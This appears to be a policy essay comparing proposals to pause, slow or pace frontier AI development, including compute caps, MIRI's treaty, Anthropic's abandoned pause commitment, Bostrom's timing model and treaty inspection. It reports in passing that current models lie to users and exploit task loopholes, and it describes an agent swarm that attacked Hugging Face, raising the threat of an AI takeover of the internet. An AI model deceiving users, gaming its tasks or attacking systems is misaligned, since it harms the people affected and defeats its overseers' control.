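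The plans that favour customers also assume that wider use is mostly harmless. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power for misuse filters rises from 4% to 11%, roughly in proportion to customers' use. That should be enough if the filters work as well for stronger models as for today's. In Gan's model, by contrast, a dangerous AI model adds to the risk every month, no matter how many people use it.

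All the 2026 proposals need far better records than companies seem to keep. Anthropic based its estimate of 6% for safety on labels its staff assigned as best they could for a single week, and Gan notes that the company plans its compute as a whole rather than by task. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to measure how the company allocates compute, and Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to have independent auditors assess their safety controls, but the agreement doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

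*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the full version of the November plan, suggests that companies publish their compute shares about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they did not count as capability research. An outside auditor would verify each report, and companies would eventually be legally liable for false ones. Auditors can distinguish training from serving customers fairly easily, but distinguishing safety research from capability research requires judgement. The US government may also need a new law. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that no existing statute explicitly mentions how companies allocate compute.

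Lifland separates unconditional pacing, such as a 10% cap on AI R&D compute for as long as AI is advancing quickly, from conditional pacing, which depends on something like a risk assessment. The unconditional cap does not put safety above all else, since it leaves 90% of compute for other uses and doesn't require companies to lower risk as far as they can. To check compliance with it, auditors only have to measure compute. Under a conditional rule they also have to measure risk or capability, and an error in that measurement can end the restrictions while AI is still dangerous or keep them in place after the danger has passed.

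## Proposals to stop or slow AI development until it is safe

A cap on research compute slows AI development but lets it continue. Some people would rather stop it until it is safe, while others would slow it but not stop it. Nearly all of them describe their restrictions as temporary, so they need rules for when to impose the restrictions and when to lift them.

### When to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, want AI development to stop now. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of their colleagues, including Scher and Abecassis, proposes a treaty to prevent this.

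They worry because a model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than from code written line by line. Researchers understand these numbers too poorly to give a model a chosen goal or to predict what it will do in new situations. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent both. Developers can correct such failures today, but they might not get the chance with an AI that could overpower humanity. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments don't tolerate anything close to that risk from other industries.

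The treaty would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover some new models that need less computing to train than models people already use. The treaty would also ban research into better algorithms for general AI. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so after five more years of such research, a permitted run could achieve what now takes 243 times as much computing. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

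The Statement on Superintelligence is much shorter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and it soon had more than 50,000 signatures (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute's announcement defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). They set no limit on computing power, so a government that adopted the prohibition would have to work out in advance which training runs might produce such a system.

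The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies should slow down enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

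In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic concluded that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

Lifland's main proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. He estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company continued it. It has also postponed training its next model by six weeks, but research continues in the meantime, so Lifland expects dangerous capabilities to arrive only two or three days later.

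### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. The Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in September 2023 set levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Training could resume when they caught up.

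Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The company argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

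That argument could be right about any single pause, but if every company makes it about its rivals, none of them stops. The old rule was also meant to hold when stopping became expensive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the new policy as an alternative to the company tying itself to the mast. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless.

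The old rule was also hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had come close to some of the thresholds, but that it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk of their helping to make weapons was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. It adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, though it found that its uncertainty gave other companies and governments little reason to follow.

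### What would allow development to restart

| Proposal | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Now | When researchers have years of success behind them and agree on how to align superintelligence, and controls on misuse are strong |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Now, for superintelligence only | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| AI Futures Project | Now | When people know with high confidence how to build AI safely, or when talks with China fail |
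| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | When safeguards fall behind capabilities | When safeguards catch up |
| Amodei, November 2026 | If Anthropic concludes that AI cannot be built safely | If it changes its mind again |

The treaty's drafters leave the exact conditions open. Besides those in the table, they mention a globally monitored project that would develop AI cautiously, and they suggest world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. They expect all this to take decades. They think a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough.

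Yudkowsky and Soares would also use the delay to enhance human intelligence, so that the enhanced people could work on alignment. They doubt that anyone alive is intelligent enough to solve it, according to an essay on restraining AI by Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself. Carlsmith expects any biological version of this plan to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the people and then wait for them to do the research.

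The Statement sets no numerical threshold for either of its two conditions. In a poll the institute released with it, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That shows support for the first condition but doesn't settle how much public support would satisfy the second. Signatories also seem to disagree about what they signed. One wrote in Asia Times that the Statement was an "unequivocal call for a global ban", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

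Only the AI Futures Project would let development resume for a reason other than safety. If talks fail and China seems determined to press ahead regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing the race, even though it would not know how to make the AI safe.

### When a condition can never be met

Russell's reading of the Statement is right only if scientists could reach a consensus while the prohibition was in force. Under MIRI's treaty, researchers would have to test their ideas on existing models and on new ones that were below the limit and trained by approved methods. Years of success with those models might not convince anyone that superintelligence would be safe. Amodei has a similar objection to the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive or scheme to any significant degree,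 so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The globally monitored project could solve this problem for the treaty by building slightly stronger systems one at a time, but only if governments let it start before the consensus existed. Otherwise, no one could gather the evidence needed to reach that consensus.

A ban on building superintelligence may be justified even if it never ends. If there is no safe way to build it, the condition for lifting the ban should never be met, and the ban will have done what its supporters wanted. If there is a safe way but no permitted experiment could reveal it, people lose the benefits forever and gain nothing. People living under the ban would find it hard to tell which situation they were in, but they can ask whether any result that researchers could obtain under the ban would persuade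 the people in charge to lift it. If none would, the ban is unconditional in practice, even if its text includes a condition for lifting it.

A ban can also be almost permanent if the condition for lifting it is possible but very unlikely to be met. If the chance of meeting it is 1% each year, the ban will last 100 years on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will still be in force after a century, longer than nearly everyone alive when it began would live.

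Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worries that a pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials who are neither old nor ill have little personal reason to hurry, and by the time they do, younger officials may have replaced them. He thinks that competition would normally prevent endless delay, but that an international body with broad discretion over timing might not face any competition.

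Carlsmith mentions expiry dates as one way to keep such a body from entrenching itself, since supporters of the ban would have to argue for renewing it. But a political quarrel could then cause the ban to lapse while AI was still dangerous. People who expect a premature restart to cause extinction will accept the risk of a ban that lasts too long, because a later generation could still correct that mistake.

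Amodei's condition has the opposite problem, because it may never require anyone to stop. No accident could prove that safe AI is impossible, since a developer can always say that more care would have prevented it. Amodei drew this lesson from the Hugging Face attack and took it as a reason to slow down and improve safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's old rule required a pause whenever safeguards fell behind, which could easily happen. Under the new rule, Anthropic could judge its current safeguards inadequate and still continue development, as long as it thought adequate ones were possible.

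### Bostrom's calculation of the best delay

Bostrom's paper is mainly about what people alive today would lose if superintelligence were delayed. In 2003 he argued for accepting very long delays, but here he leaves out future generations and reaches a very different conclusion. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

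His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have 40 years left to live on average without it. If it kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

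A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes that they die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and that the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady rate r. His formula implies that they should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The risk at the start affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept in the end:

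| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Under this rule, people wait as long as another year of research improves their prospects by more than they lose through deaths in that year. If research makes little progress, they should launch under this rule even at a 69% risk of extinction, because waiting would hardly help. Someone with a fixed risk threshold would refuse to launch at that risk.

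Bostrom then changes the assumptions. In the basic model, the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or value each extra year of life less than the one before. The best delay is shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst off should also wait less.

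He also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its total length. Researchers now have to guess what an AI that matches people at everything will be like. Once they have one, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so he expects very fast progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about a year after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause at that point for some months or a few years, and in many of them it is also to speed up development beforehand.

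MIRI's drafters would stop before anyone trains such a system. Once it exists, someone could do great harm just by running it, so governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspection. The case for preferring Bostrom's pause depends on a company being able to keep a dangerous system contained while researchers study it, and his model assumes that nothing goes wrong during that time.

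### Objections to the calculation

Many readers objected to the premise of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the model leaves out such wishes. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He added that people's concern for their children is a reason to wait and their concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. This answers only part of the objection, since someone with no children or living parents may still care whether humanity survives.

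The formula also treats very different outcomes as equal. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. Under the formula, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would then be acceptable as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, because most people think there is a limit to how many may be killed for the benefit of others.

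Other commenters said the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and gives too little attention to longevity research as another way of saving lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer delay better, though he said it had been slow so far. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could drive research into secret or military projects, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate until progress resumes in a dangerous leap.

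Carlsmith disputes the death rate in Bostrom's model. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, while the actual figure is about 60 million of the world's eight billion, or 0.75%. Bostrom gets his rate by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years that the average person has left, but most of them come late in that period, so Carlsmith's rate is more accurate for a delay of a few years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula with Carlsmith's rate gives a launch after about 20 years instead of nine, at a risk of 6% instead of 19%. The delay would be somewhat shorter than 20 years if the formula accounted for the rise in the present population's death rate as it aged.

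### Lives lost by waiting and lives saved

The investor Marc Andreessen argued against delay more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His opposition to slowing down is as unconditional as the commitment to put safety above all else. He gives no level of risk at which developers should slow down, so no evidence could count as a reason to do so.

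Andreessen's claim is plausible, but it leaves out the lives that a delay could save. If a safe superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths, each year of delay leads to about 62 million deaths. But if the delay also lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves an average of 80 million of the people now alive. Slowing down therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points for each year of delay. Andreessen dismisses existential risk, and if he is right that it is close to zero, his conclusion follows. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, shares Andreessen's hopes for medicine and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. That delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than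 about two points.

The same arithmetic is a problem for a halt that lasts decades. If the risk of extinction is 10%, as in MIRI's more cautious argument, eliminating it would save as many existing people as die in about 13 years. On these assumptions, a longer halt would cause more deaths among them than it prevented. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this result because they think extinction is almost certain. The treaty's drafters can reply that narrow AI would still save many lives during the halt. The Future of Life Institute also wants companies to build AI tools for health and energy. Carlsmith suspects such tools will provide less of what superintelligence could offer than their supporters hope.

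Counting future generations makes a much longer delay worthwhile, though not an endless one. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, and supposes that a safe superintelligence would remove it. Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year:

- After about nine years the remaining risk is 7.5%, and another year of waiting lowers it by less than the 0.75% of people who die in a year. Someone who counts only existing people should stop waiting around then.
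- After about 28 years it is 1%, and another year lowers it by no more than the 0.1% risk from other dangers. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should stop waiting too.
- After about 72 years it is 0.01%. The extra 44 years have removed less than one percentage point of risk from AI, and have exposed humanity to other dangers with a total risk of about 4.3%.

Carlsmith therefore warns against very high fixed standards, such as a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among scientists. Even a person who cared only about survival would be wrong to insist on them. He still expects a wise, well-coordinated world to delay superintelligence for several years. Using an earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder also concluded that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival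 should accept more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to whichever company is ahead.

### Rival states

All these calculations assume that someone can decide when everyone launches. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to be global, and propose enforcing it with diplomacy and sanctions first, and with stronger measures if those fail.

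Amodei thinks the danger from authoritarian rivals rules out a pause, while Lifland thinks it makes an international deal necessary. Lifland expects it to take many years to reduce the risk to a very low level, far longer than any lead the United States has. Amodei also wants talks with China, but Lifland interprets his November essay as suggesting that careful development at home could nearly be enough.

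Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US is in a stronger position than a lead of a few months implies, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. It could match China's research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and applications. This supports slowing down more than a long stop. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a country with a ninth of the compute would take about 25 months to catch up with one that had stopped completely.

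Whether rivals would keep an agreement depends partly on what they believe about the risk. Carlsmith imagines two countries that each face a 50% risk of extinction if they build superintelligence first, a 60% risk if the other does, and a 10% risk if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too. But if it expects its rival to go slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so it has a strong reason to go slowly too. Neither country would then want to cheat if both believed these numbers and trusted each other to act on them, but a government that agreed with Andreessen about the risk would not have this reason to go slowly.

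### What inspectors would have to do

MIRI's proposed treaty would give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips, at least at first. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, work that can be done in any building. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

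Carlsmith thinks inspectors could limit chips well enough to hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. He is much less confident that they could limit research on algorithms, especially when a foreign government is protecting the researchers, and he considers this a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a halt lasting decades. To reliably detect such research anywhere, inspectors would need surveillance powers that he finds frightening in themselves.

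Inspectors would find it harder to oversee a restart than a halt. To approve a new system, they would need to see how it worked, and some might pass what they learned to a rival. An American company can show its methods to an American regulator, but the United States would hesitate to show its most advanced AI to a body that included Chinese officials. Governments might avoid the problem by never approving anything, but the halt would then be permanent even if researchers had found a safe method.

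Amodei's plan requires less of inspectors. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees, and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic has already let some in. The evaluators would have no access to laboratories in countries that refused to take part.

The treaty's drafters admit that governments could abuse its powers to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development could concentrate power, but he worries most about plans in which a single project or country controls AI and enforces the rules on everyone else. Like the world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction, such a plan could lead to a permanent loss of freedom. A body able to stop every AI project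 on Earth might be too powerful for anyone to make it give up that power once AI was safe.

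## Calls for safety to take all talent and attention

A treaty would stop dangerous research by law. The research would also stop if the people doing it chose to work on safety instead. Some people who worry about AI, many of them in the effective altruism movement, have tried to persuade these researchers to switch.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement, described its beginnings in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that grew out of it. He wanted to build on two ideas that almost anyone could accept: that helping others is an important part of a moral life, and that saving ten lives is ten times as important as saving one. When he compared 108 ways of improving people's health, the best seemed to do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst.

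Anyone impressed by such differences has a reason to put everything into the best cause, and many effective altruists now think that cause is AI safety. Others disagree. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) points out that much of the movement still works on other problems, and that the charity evaluator GiveWell has helped save about 340,000 lives.

### A monopoly on talent

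In a post on a forum for effective altruists, a behavioural scientist urged the movement to recruit every capability researcher into safety work. He compared capability research to burning fossil fuels, because each company gains from its own progress while everyone shares the risk. Volunteers would talk to researchers one at a time and learn which arguments worked. Newcomers to safety research would then train more newcomers. Safety work would also gain so much prestige that a job in capability research, like one at an oil company, would pay well but earn little respect.

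He wanted all the world's talented AI researchers to work on safety. The campaign would continue until most AI research was about safety, or until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The commitment is therefore conditional, though having most researchers work on safety would not in itself make AI safe. One commenter replied that the world needs only enough safety researchers to solve the problem in time. Nobody knows whether that number is twice the number working on capability or a millionth of it.

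The commenter also doubted that capability researchers were the best people to recruit. Suppose that 100,000 people work on capability and 1,000 on safety, and that each doubling of effort in a field brings the same amount of progress. If 1,000 people switch from capability to safety, safety effort doubles, while capability effort falls by 1%, about a seventieth of a doubling. Nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety work, so recruiting 1,000 equally able students would help almost as much.

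A supporter of the plan answered that fewer than 1,000 people account for most progress in general AI, so persuading those few would matter a great deal. Wiblin similarly writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence. But a company can make progress without most of its staff. By Tadepalli's equation for software progress, a company that lost half its capability researchers but kept all its compute would continue at 68% of its former speed. If it lost 90%, it would continue at 28%. It could also offer higher pay to replace them or have AI do more of the work.

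Safety research might not have had room for the recruits either. When the scientist wrote, one training course had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants and another about 40 of 200. The commenter also warned that researchers might resent an organised effort to convert them, and that reckless people who learned from the campaign how powerful AI might become could decide to build it first.

### 80,000 Hours' change of focus

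80,000 Hours also wants to move talent towards AI safety, but has never asked for all of it. In March 2025, its chief executive announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that the organisation would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the organisation decided to go further because AGI might arrive soon and carries significant risks that few people have worked on reducing. The staff also thought early work would have more influence because governments had not yet settled the laws on AI. They described the decision as "taking a bet" that might not succeed.

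80,000 Hours still does not think that everyone who wants to maximise the impact of their career should work on AI. When the staff chose what other work to keep, they considered how much time it would take from AI. Articles on other subjects take up writers' time, so the staff expected to publish hardly any. Adding other kinds of jobs to the job board takes almost no time, so they still list them, though they have become choosier. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, which criticises the organisation for consulting too few people, puts the share of new content about AGI at roughly 80%. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed global health, factory farming and climate change among the organisation's core problems.

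The staff said they would change course if the evidence changed, but set a "reasonably high threshold" for doing so and named no event that would meet it. Forum user untanglerfish asked them to promise publicly to return to their broader focus if, for example, AI models failed a stated test by 2030. Such a promise would have made the condition easier to check. In March 2025 Bowerman called AGI plausible by 2030, while an April version of the statement gives the timeframe as "within the next decade". If AGI did not arrive by either date, that would not prove the staff wrong, since a plausible event may not happen.

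In a discussion of the change, Koehler said that a central challenge for effective altruism is staying open to changing one's mind while pursuing a plan with enough focus to succeed. A public trigger for reconsidering the strategy would help with both, because staff would know when to reconsider it and wouldn't have to do so every month. It would also protect them from their own interests, since people who have built their careers on a strategy may be slow to notice that it has failed. By early 2026 the organisation had 50 staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, and was about to publish a career guide that calls AI the most pressing issue facing society.

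### Why a donor might give everything to one cause

Karnofsky warned effective altruists in 2022 that maximising is dangerous, but he had earlier defended giving everything to one cause. In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, he presents the argument as a dialogue between utilitarian and non-utilitarian versions of himself about a donor with $1 billion. In their example, every $2,000 spent on bednets prevents a child from dying of malaria, and every $15,000 spent on American schools gives a student a much better education. If the price of preventing a death stays the same, spending the full sum on bednets would prevent 500,000 deaths. Moving $100 million to schools would help about 6,700 students, but 50,000 more children would die.

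The non-utilitarian objects that sensible people spread their resources. The utilitarian replies that people buy more than bananas because the hundredth banana of the week is worth less than the first, and that investors diversify because losing half their savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help. Neither reason applies when a donor's last $2,000 prevents a death just as the first did. The donor might still want to spread donations in case the bednets don't work, but each potential recipient has the same chance of being helped whether the donor certainly helps a million people or has an even chance of helping two million or nobody.

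Safety has no special status in this argument. Driving two or three miles carries roughly a one in 100 million chance of death, and people gladly drive that far for a day at the beach. The utilitarian concludes that a day at the beach for each of 100 million people can outweigh one person's death. So if beach trips were cheap enough, the whole $1 billion could go to them. Someone who gives safety lexical priority could never accept this.

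Diminishing returns do apply to the world as a whole. If everyone gave to bednets, every child at risk of malaria would soon have a net. The utilitarian therefore says that the world's giving should be diverse, though each donor's need not be. If the world spends $10 billion too little on global health, a donor with $1 billion can put all of it towards the gap.

This is a good defence of 80,000 Hours, which provides a small part of the world's career advice. It does not support the proposal for a monopoly on talent, because a plan for nearly all the world's AI researchers would determine how the world as a whole allocates them. The millionth safety researcher would probably be less useful than the first, even if the thousandth were just as useful.

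### How supporters of a goal can harm it

*EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* concerns what happens to people who put one goal above everything else in their lives. In the earlier dialogue, Karnofsky's utilitarian had applied his theory only to good acts that people usually consider optional, such as donating. In the later essay, Karnofsky warns against applying it to everything. His warning is for anyone who isn't sure they have the right goal, which he thought included effective altruists, since they are maximising something they can't define or measure.

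He illustrated this with a disagreement about the far future. Some effective altruists think a future with more people is better, while others think almost the opposite, because some of those lives could be terrible. If both groups maximised without restraint, each would regard the other as an enemy. People who want to maximise safety from AI could divide in the same way. Some believe it is safest to stop development, while others believe it is safest for a careful company to stay ahead of reckless ones. Anyone in either group who cared only about safety would have reason to sabotage the other group.

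Karnofsky also doubted that any formula could replace the many habits that make people decent. Someone who derived every action from a single goal might refuse to help a friend at an inconvenient time, or take no interest in subjects not clearly related to it. The natural reply is again that someone who maximised correctly would already have counted these dangers.

He replies that honesty is good partly for its own sake, so its usefulness isn't the only reason to preserve it. He also distinguishes having a goal from spreading it, since a campaign reaches ordinary people, who may lie where a perfect maximiser would not. Suppose that 100 people each do one unit of safety work a year. A campaign convinces them that nothing else matters, and they all do 30% more. But a fifth of them also decide that they may mislead funders and colleagues, and the resulting distrust wastes 40% of everybody's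 work. The total falls from 100 units to 100 × 1.3 × 0.6 = 78.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer is consistent, because safety can be the right thing to maximise even if telling people so makes them less safe. A leader who cared only about safety would then do better to urge people to keep their promises and value other things too. But if the leader privately thought those other things were worthless, this advice would be a deception of the kind Karnofsky feared.

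Some people thought the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX later in 2022 confirmed his warning. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Ord told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried had been a committed utilitarian before he heard of effective altruism, but that pride, shame and simple error might explain what he did. Bankman-Fried also seems to have made bets that lost money on average, which no competent maximiser would choose. The case is a reason to worry about people who pursue a goal without restraint, but it is weak evidence that the goal caused the fraud.

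One reader of Karnofsky's essay thought he had misjudged the pressures on effective altruists, who want to be liked, want normal lives, and fear embarrassing one another by seeming strange. The reader thought these pressures towards moderation were stronger than the wish to seem hardcore, so the movement was more likely to forget why maximising matters than to overdo it. Both could be right about different people, since a movement can be moderate on average and still suffer badly from its few extreme members.

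### The last tenth of the effort

Ord thinks that people should usually not maximise even a good goal. In the interview he compares saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. Nearly all the moral difference is between saving one and saving 99, yet a strict maximiser says that only saving 100 is right. He therefore prefers to strive for excellence rather than perfection. His interviewer suggested changing the movement's aim from doing the most good to doing "most of the good that you can".

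Progress toward a goal is quick at first because people take the best opportunities before the others. Later opportunities add less, and the final ones may do great damage to everything else. Someone who takes up running becomes fitter and probably happier, but might have to give up a career and most friendships to gain the last few seconds needed for the fastest time physically possible. Ord compares this to a hospital that meets its waiting-time target by neglecting the quality of care.

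A simple formula shows how much a person could save by stopping early. Let x be the share of effort that goes to safety work, and let S be the safety it achieves, as a share of what full effort would achieve:

S = 1 − (1 − x)²

| Effort on safety | Safety achieved | Effort left for other goods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 96% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | None |

Cutting safety effort from 100% to 90% reduces safety by 1% and frees a tenth of the effort for other goods. Suppose full effort on safety produces a value of 1, and the same effort spent entirely on other goods would produce a value of c. The cut then gains 0.1c and loses 0.01, so it is worthwhile if c is more than 0.1. The best share for safety work is 1 − c/2, which is 90% if c is 0.2 and 99% if c is 0.02. On this formula, people should always reserve some effort for other goods, but those who think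 safety is vastly more valuable will reserve very little.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve S, whose slope, 2(1 − x), falls to zero at full effort. The formula therefore assumes that the very last bit of safety work achieves nothing. If returns are still steep at full effort, the last 10% of effort may be worth spending on safety. In the earlier model of a safety budget, spending the last tenth raised the chance of survival from about 73.9% to 75%. When the surviving future was worth ten times as much as the other good, this raised total value from 7.46 to 7.5, so putting everything into safety was the best choice.

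Returns can even increase towards the end. By Tadepalli's equation, persuading 90% of a company's capability researchers to leave would slow its research by 72%, or 0.8 points for each 1% of researchers. Persuading the other 10% would remove the remaining 28% of its speed, or 2.8 points for each 1%. Someone trying to stop capability research this way would therefore get less than a proportional slowdown from recruiting most of the staff, although the last researchers would presumably be the hardest to persuade.

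Ord's argument is strongest for whole lives and whole societies, where the last tenth of the effort would require sacrificing sleep, friendship and honesty. It is weaker for an organisation with a narrow job. When 80,000 Hours stops writing about careers in nuclear security, for example, it loses articles that somebody else could write.

### Trading with people who have other values

Ord's argument so far assumes that a person values several things or is unsure what matters, but he has another argument for people who are certain that only one thing matters. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small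 sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

Even opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both support. Ord notes that this can work even if each thinks their own campaign is somewhat more effective than the other.

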